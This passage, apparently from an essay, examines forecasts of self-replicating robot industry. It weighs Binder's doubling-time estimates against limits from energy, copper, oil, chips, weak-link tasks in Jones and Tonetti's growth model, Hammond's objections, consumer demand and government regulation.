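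Growth at this speed also couldn't last long on Earth. If the power supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow from today's level to what panels covering all the land would produce in about four and a half months. Some materials would run short sooner. The design would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about five times today's world power use, though seawater contains more iodine and other panels could avoid caesium. By Binder's figures, demand for copper would exceed known resources once panels covered a little more than a quarter of the land, although he writes that copper would run short only after they covered most of it.

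### Machines built from molecules

Nanotechnology might avoid some of these drawbacks by building with individual molecules, but chemists and engineers have long disagreed about whether it could work. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that tiny robotic fingers would be too thick to work among atoms and would stick to the atoms they held. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines in the 1980s, replied that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules without such fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where they can't make steel or silicon crystals. Living cells therefore support Drexler's case that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they are much weaker evidence that such machines could make everything industry needs.

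Even if general molecular manufacturing works, it would still be limited by energy. A battery can't store more energy than its chemical bonds can hold, and making the battery means forming bonds of similar strength. Binder's iron battery takes 3.8 megajoules to build for each megajoule it delivers, even though its main ingredient is ordinary iron ore. Molecular machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face the same limits, so he expects them to take weeks to double as well. If they used sunlight where it fell and moved almost nothing, the main limit would be the thickness of the panels, and he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

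## What could slow or stop self-expanding industry?

Obstacles could delay the growth of robot-run industry, slow it down, or limit its final size, with very different results. Suppose an industry doubles every year, growing 1,024-fold in ten years. Starting three years late would reduce that to 128-fold. Doubling every two years instead would reduce it to 32-fold, and the industry would fall further behind every year. If resources ran out at 100 times its original size, the industry would grow normally for more than six years and then stop.

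### Weak links

Economists who expect slow growth mostly point to weak links, the slowly improving tasks that other tasks can't replace. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses computers as an example. People now carry about 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as they did in the early 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times richer, because transistors can't replace food, housing or nursing.

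Jones and Tonetti use a formula to show how strong this effect could be. Suppose machines start to do unlimited amounts of some tasks, which account for a share s of the economy, while the output of every other task stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task can make up for too little of another. If σ is zero, more of one task can't help at all, just as extra left shoes can't make up for missing right ones. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. The table shows how much total output would rise.

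| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software (2 per cent of GDP) | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 6 per cent |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19 per cent | 50 per cent | 238 per cent |

Unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

The formula also applies to physical work. If factories, mines and power stations made up a third of GDP and their output became unlimited, GDP would rise by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3. Physical production could therefore grow enormously while GDP, which also counts services such as haircuts and nursing, changed little. Jones and Tonetti forecast income and Binder forecasts physical output, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

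### A forecast of 4 per cent by 2040

Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly machines take over tasks by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines began to do them. By this count, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people fell by about 1.7 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it every 41 years.

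Jones and Tonetti projected this process forward with a model in which automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which leads to more automation. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they found that output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than if growth had stayed constant. They marked the paper very preliminary and called their reliance on ChatGPT its key "weak link". In the March version, the gain by 2060 fell to 13 per cent.

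These small gains come from assuming that AI continues the historical pattern. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice its usual rate, so the time it takes to reach infinite income, about 40 years, is more informative than the dates. Jones concludes that large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

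In Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, when the division of income between workers and owners of capital is stable, income per person grows at roughly the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus 1.43 times the rate at which the share of tasks done by people shrinks. Growth of 30 per cent would require that share to shrink by about a sixth every year, roughly ten times as fast as it has since 1950.

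General-purpose robots could plausibly bring about such a change because one design would take over many tasks at once, whereas the machines in Jones and Tonetti's data mostly took over tasks one at a time. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general manual work by about 2030, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to this date. Today's factory robots provide little evidence that general-purpose robots will arrive that soon. But even if they arrived in 2045, the historical rate would be a poor guide to what happened next.

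Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises other parts of the model. In the model, new ideas improve the machines for every task by fixed proportions, whereas real companies would direct research towards the tasks that held them back. If electricians were the last scarce workers, their wages would rise, and so would the reward for inventing a robot that could do wiring. The model also has no AI workers who could multiply faster than people. Changing either feature would probably speed up growth, but Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than modelling them.

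### If people still do one task in twenty

Binder's reply, that production could still grow 20-fold if people had to do one task in 20, relies on workers moving to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula instead holds the output of those tasks fixed, as if the workers whom machines replaced stayed idle. Their growth model does let workers move, and assumes that everyone can do every remaining task immediately. Suppose people do all the work at first, and machines then do 95 per cent of tasks without limit. Output rises 3.6-fold if the replaced workers stay idle, but about 72-fold if they all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, because those tasks then have 20 times as many workers.

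Binder seems to mean one in 20 of the tasks people do today, whereas Jones and Tonetti count all tasks, including the 81 per cent that machines already do. If people kept 5 per cent of all tasks, down from 19 per cent today, the number of people on each remaining task could rise to only 3.8 times today's level. Production could then double about twice before it needed more workers, compared with more than four times on Binder's count.

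Retraining could also take longer than either side assumes. Suppose the last job that still needs humans has a trained workforce that can grow by only 10 per cent a year. Once all those workers are busy, industry can't grow faster than that unless each of them gets more done. Industry would then take about seven years to double, however quickly the robots could multiply.

Binder expects AI to have automated the final tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. This is plausible for technically hard tasks, since an economy of that size could fund a great deal of research, but less plausible for tasks that the law requires people to do.

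Which tasks still need people may matter more than how many do. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will keep some jobs for at least several decades, such as comforting a confused patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sports, and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only rewiring and perhaps negotiation have much to do with making more machines. Binder argues that babysitters and lawyers are irrelevant to how fast industry could expand. He is right about physical output, but that makes difficult industrial jobs, such as repairing a furnace, more important.

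*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that the slowest task determines growth in the long run, but that partial automation can still cause a temporary period of fast growth. Even a temporary boom of four doublings would make physical industry 16 times as large.

Companies may also take years to use machines that already work. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), AI could cause major changes, including faster medical research, while total growth rises only modestly for a couple of decades. Binder replies that AI would spread more like skilled workers arriving than like cars, and that slow adoption could delay the explosion but not prevent it. His comparison suits office work better than manual work, because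 robots have to be built before companies can use them.

### Ore and oil

Mining gets harder as people use up the best deposits. Mined copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent now. When the copper content halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes about twice as much equipment.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use. If a larger economy used copper in the same way, doubling its size would require mining about as much again. The table shows Binder's estimates of the poorest ore miners would then have to use.

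| Size of the economy | Copper content of the ore | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 per cent | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37 per cent | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25 per cent | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15 per cent | 3.3 times |

In rock that contains less than about 0.1 per cent copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from ore. There may not be enough copper in richer deposits for an economy ten times as large as today's. At today's rate of use, that economy would contain about 8 billion tonnes of copper, but geologists put total resources, including undiscovered ones, at 5 to 6 billion.

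Aluminium could replace much of the copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors with aluminium windings are about 30 per cent larger, which matters more in a robot's wrist than in a factory pump.

Metal supply would barely slow growth over the first few doublings. Heavy industry mostly uses iron, which is so plentiful that mining it would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times as large. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. If industry were growing at 0.79 a year, this would lengthen its doubling time by about a week.

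Some minor metals could cause more trouble. The strongest common magnets, which make compact motors possible, need a little dysprosium to work at high temperatures. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times as much unwanted material to get enough of it. Motors can use other magnets, but cheap ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

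Oil is scarcer. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building today's factories, roads and machines took roughly 500 billion barrels. Building three more sets would use up the rest, so he says an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the oil.

But this counts only the oil used to build things. Binder estimates that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels once trucks, chemical plants and other users are included. At that rate, the oil would run out when the economy was only about two and a half to three times its present size, and it would probably get expensive well before then.

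Running short of oil would not stop growth, because there is far more natural gas and coal. Companies can already turn both into liquid fuel, though replacing oil would require many more plants. Coal could support many doublings of industry, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

### Electricity without fossil fuels

An economy that stopped burning fuel would need only about 1.4 times as much electricity if, as Binder assumes, one unit of electricity replaces three units of energy from fuel. The extra machinery is a larger problem, because solar farms with batteries and nuclear plants both take more machinery to build per unit of power than fuel-burning plants. Binder estimates that at today's costs this would make the doubling time closer to two years than to one.

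Cheaper solar panels and batteries would shorten the doubling time, but a need for more storage might lengthen it. One reader of Binder's series objected that four hours of batteries is far too little for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed. Factories could instead run only in sunlight, but they would lose much of the benefit of robots that can work around the clock.

Governments would have to choose between faster industrial growth and limiting climate change. A country in an arms race might burn coal to double its industrial capacity sooner, even if burning it left everyone worse off.

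The Industrial Revolution shows that an economy can escape a resource limit by changing what it uses. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on why land rents stayed almost flat after 1750, even though population, wages and capital grew quickly. If the economy had still depended as much on land, rents should have risen sharply. They probably didn't because coal and steam replaced firewood, animals and farmland as sources of energy. This precedent supports optimism about replacing copper or oil, which already have substitutes. It is less relevant to sunlight, because the amount that reaches the ground would still limit solar power.

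### Why a three-year mine doesn't mean a three-year doubling time

Even if a mine takes three years to build, mining can double in less time, because companies can build many mines at once and start new ones before the old ones are finished.

Suppose the economy doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build. In three years the economy will need eight times as much ore as now, so companies must have seven mines under construction for every one working today. The mines then open on schedule, and ore output doubles every year despite the construction time.

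The delay still ties up money and equipment in unfinished mines. If companies spend evenly over the three years, the unfinished mines hold about 2.4 times as much capital as the working ones, so mining needs about 3.4 times as much capital per tonne as it would without the delay. This slows growth only slightly, because mining is only about 1 per cent of the economy's output. The same delay in a large industry such as electricity would slow growth much more.

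Long building times can delay the boom at the start, even if they hardly affect how fast industry doubles later. If a mine takes three years to build and nobody has begun any extra ones before the boom, no new mines will open for the first three years. Until then, industry has to run the existing mines harder, recycle scrap, or use less metal.

### Can money overcome the long wait for chips?

One reader of Binder's series had expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital every year, but thought they probably wouldn't prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, so industry could make up for long waits by building more chip plants in advance.

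The reader was not convinced, because chip-making is extremely complicated and it may not be possible to expand it that quickly at any price. The shortage might also appear only after the fourth doubling, when demand would be 16 times as high. Another reader suggested that the trouble might be limited to the most advanced chips, which depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light and are very hard to make. Companies could expand production of older chips much more easily.

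Binder's argument works for mines because a company can dig many similar mines at once. It works less well if each new chip plant needs equipment from a supplier that is hard to expand. Buyers with more money can place more orders, but the lens makers and machine builders needed to fill them take time to develop.

How much slow chip production would hold back growth depends on how much computing each robot needs. In Binder's model of the transition, the United States has about 20 million robots after four years, doing the work of 80 million people. If one $425,000 server can run enough robots to do the work of 130 people, they need about 615,000 servers, which cost about $260 billion. An economy that size could pay several times the normal price to get them sooner. If the robots needed 100 times as much computing, the servers would cost $26 trillion, about as much as all the private buildings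 and equipment in American industry. Chips would then be one of the main things the economy had to make, and slow chip production would slow the whole expansion.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Binder acknowledges that a thousandfold higher cost could slow growth substantially. The reader's concern is most serious for the first few years, before companies have had time to expand the whole supply chain or redesign robots to use simpler chips.

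### Hammond's case against explosive growth

Samuel Hammond makes a broader economic argument in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine world GDP growing by 30 per cent a year for long. He was responding to earlier growth models, including the one in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, and wrote before Binder published his calculations.

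Hammond's main objection is that these models depend on exactly constant returns to scale. If 1 per cent more capital produces even slightly less than 1 per cent more output, growth eventually fades.

If output grows less than proportionally with capital, growth slows, but this can take a long time. Suppose 1 per cent more capital produces only 0.95 per cent more output, and the doubling time starts at one year. After capital has grown a thousandfold, the doubling time is still only 1.4 years. If 1 per cent more capital produces 0.8 per cent more output, the doubling time reaches four years by then. Small departures from proportional growth hardly matter over the first few doublings, though they matter a great deal over centuries. Larger departures, such as the 0.77 in Hanson's model, would slow growth much sooner.

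Hammond also cites evidence that research is getting less productive. In the United States, the same amount of effort yields half as much progress every 13 years. This is a good reason to doubt that doubling times would keep shrinking, but it does not cast doubt on Binder's figure of about a year, because his calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves.

Hammond also points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker less valuable. But those workers don't bring new factories and power stations with them. In a self-expanding industry, robots and the equipment they use multiply together, so extra robots would lose value only if the other equipment grew more slowly.

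Hammond is more persuasive about institutions. China has grown by about 10 per cent a year, but it was catching up with richer countries. He writes that a person can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. Courts, planning offices and property laws would have to handle decades of change every year. He thinks explosive growth would require huge violations of property rights and a change of regime. A government could avoid some of these conflicts by setting aside special zones for automated industry, but mines, dams and power lines would still need land that other people own.

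### Who would buy the output?

Production also needs buyers. Hammond argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, output would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse, leaving the equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". He also doubts that people's wants are infinite, since even someone with a hundred cars has only 24 hours a day to drive them.

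Demand probably wouldn't limit the first few doublings of physical output. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, or over three doublings. People would also find new uses for cheap production, such as custom-built mansions. They wouldn't have to postpone this consumption for the economy to grow fast. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would consumption.

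People must also be able to pay for what they want. If robots did most of the work, many people would lose their wages, and the poorest already have little money. They could buy the output only if they owned some of the machines or if governments gave them an income. Jones notes that an economy that produced so much would have an enormous amount to share, and that rich countries already redistribute a good deal. Whether they would redistribute enough, and whether they would share anything with other countries, are political questions.

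Growth could also continue without consumers. Another reader of Binder's series compared the automated economy to a player building factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on what the native animals want. Two governments in an arms race could keep buying weapons and the factories to make them. The person who had asked about demand replied that these are special scenarios rather than ordinary economic growth, and that seems right. After about three or four doublings, growth would depend increasingly on what a few powerful owners or governments wanted.

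### Could governments hold it back?

Governments could delay an industrial explosion, but Binder doubts that they could prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have far more industry, because a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to use it would never go away.

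This is a strong argument against relying on a ban in one country, but a weaker one against an agreement among the few countries that matter most at the start. Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoids, and one Taiwanese company makes most advanced AI chips, so a country that ignored the agreement might be unable to buy what it needed. Automated industry would also be hard to hide, since it consists of mines, power stations and enormous factories. Governments can act quickly on AI when alarmed. Binder mentions, for example, that the United States temporarily restricted exports of the AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

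As more countries learned to make chips and robots, a few suppliers would lose the ability to hold the others back. Binder also argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government with automated factories and weapons would need its citizens less. If so, people who wanted to slow the expansion would have more influence before it began than afterwards.

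Milder rules could matter more than bans. Pollution limits, safety inspections and local objections to power lines could each add months to construction, though they would not stop industry from growing. Competition between countries would push governments to relax these rules, but not necessarily to abolish them. Countries already compete today and still differ widely in how easily companies can build.

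Governments may or may not let robots multiply, and we can't predict which from production accounts. This is another reason to agree with Grilo that we can learn little from Binder's analyses about how likely an industrial explosion is. Binder compares people who dismiss explosive growth to Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Binder writes that whether a chain reaction was possible was a question for physicists. The comparison is fair when an objection ignores how fast machines could make more machines, but nobody could have used physics to predict whether a government would pay for a bomb.
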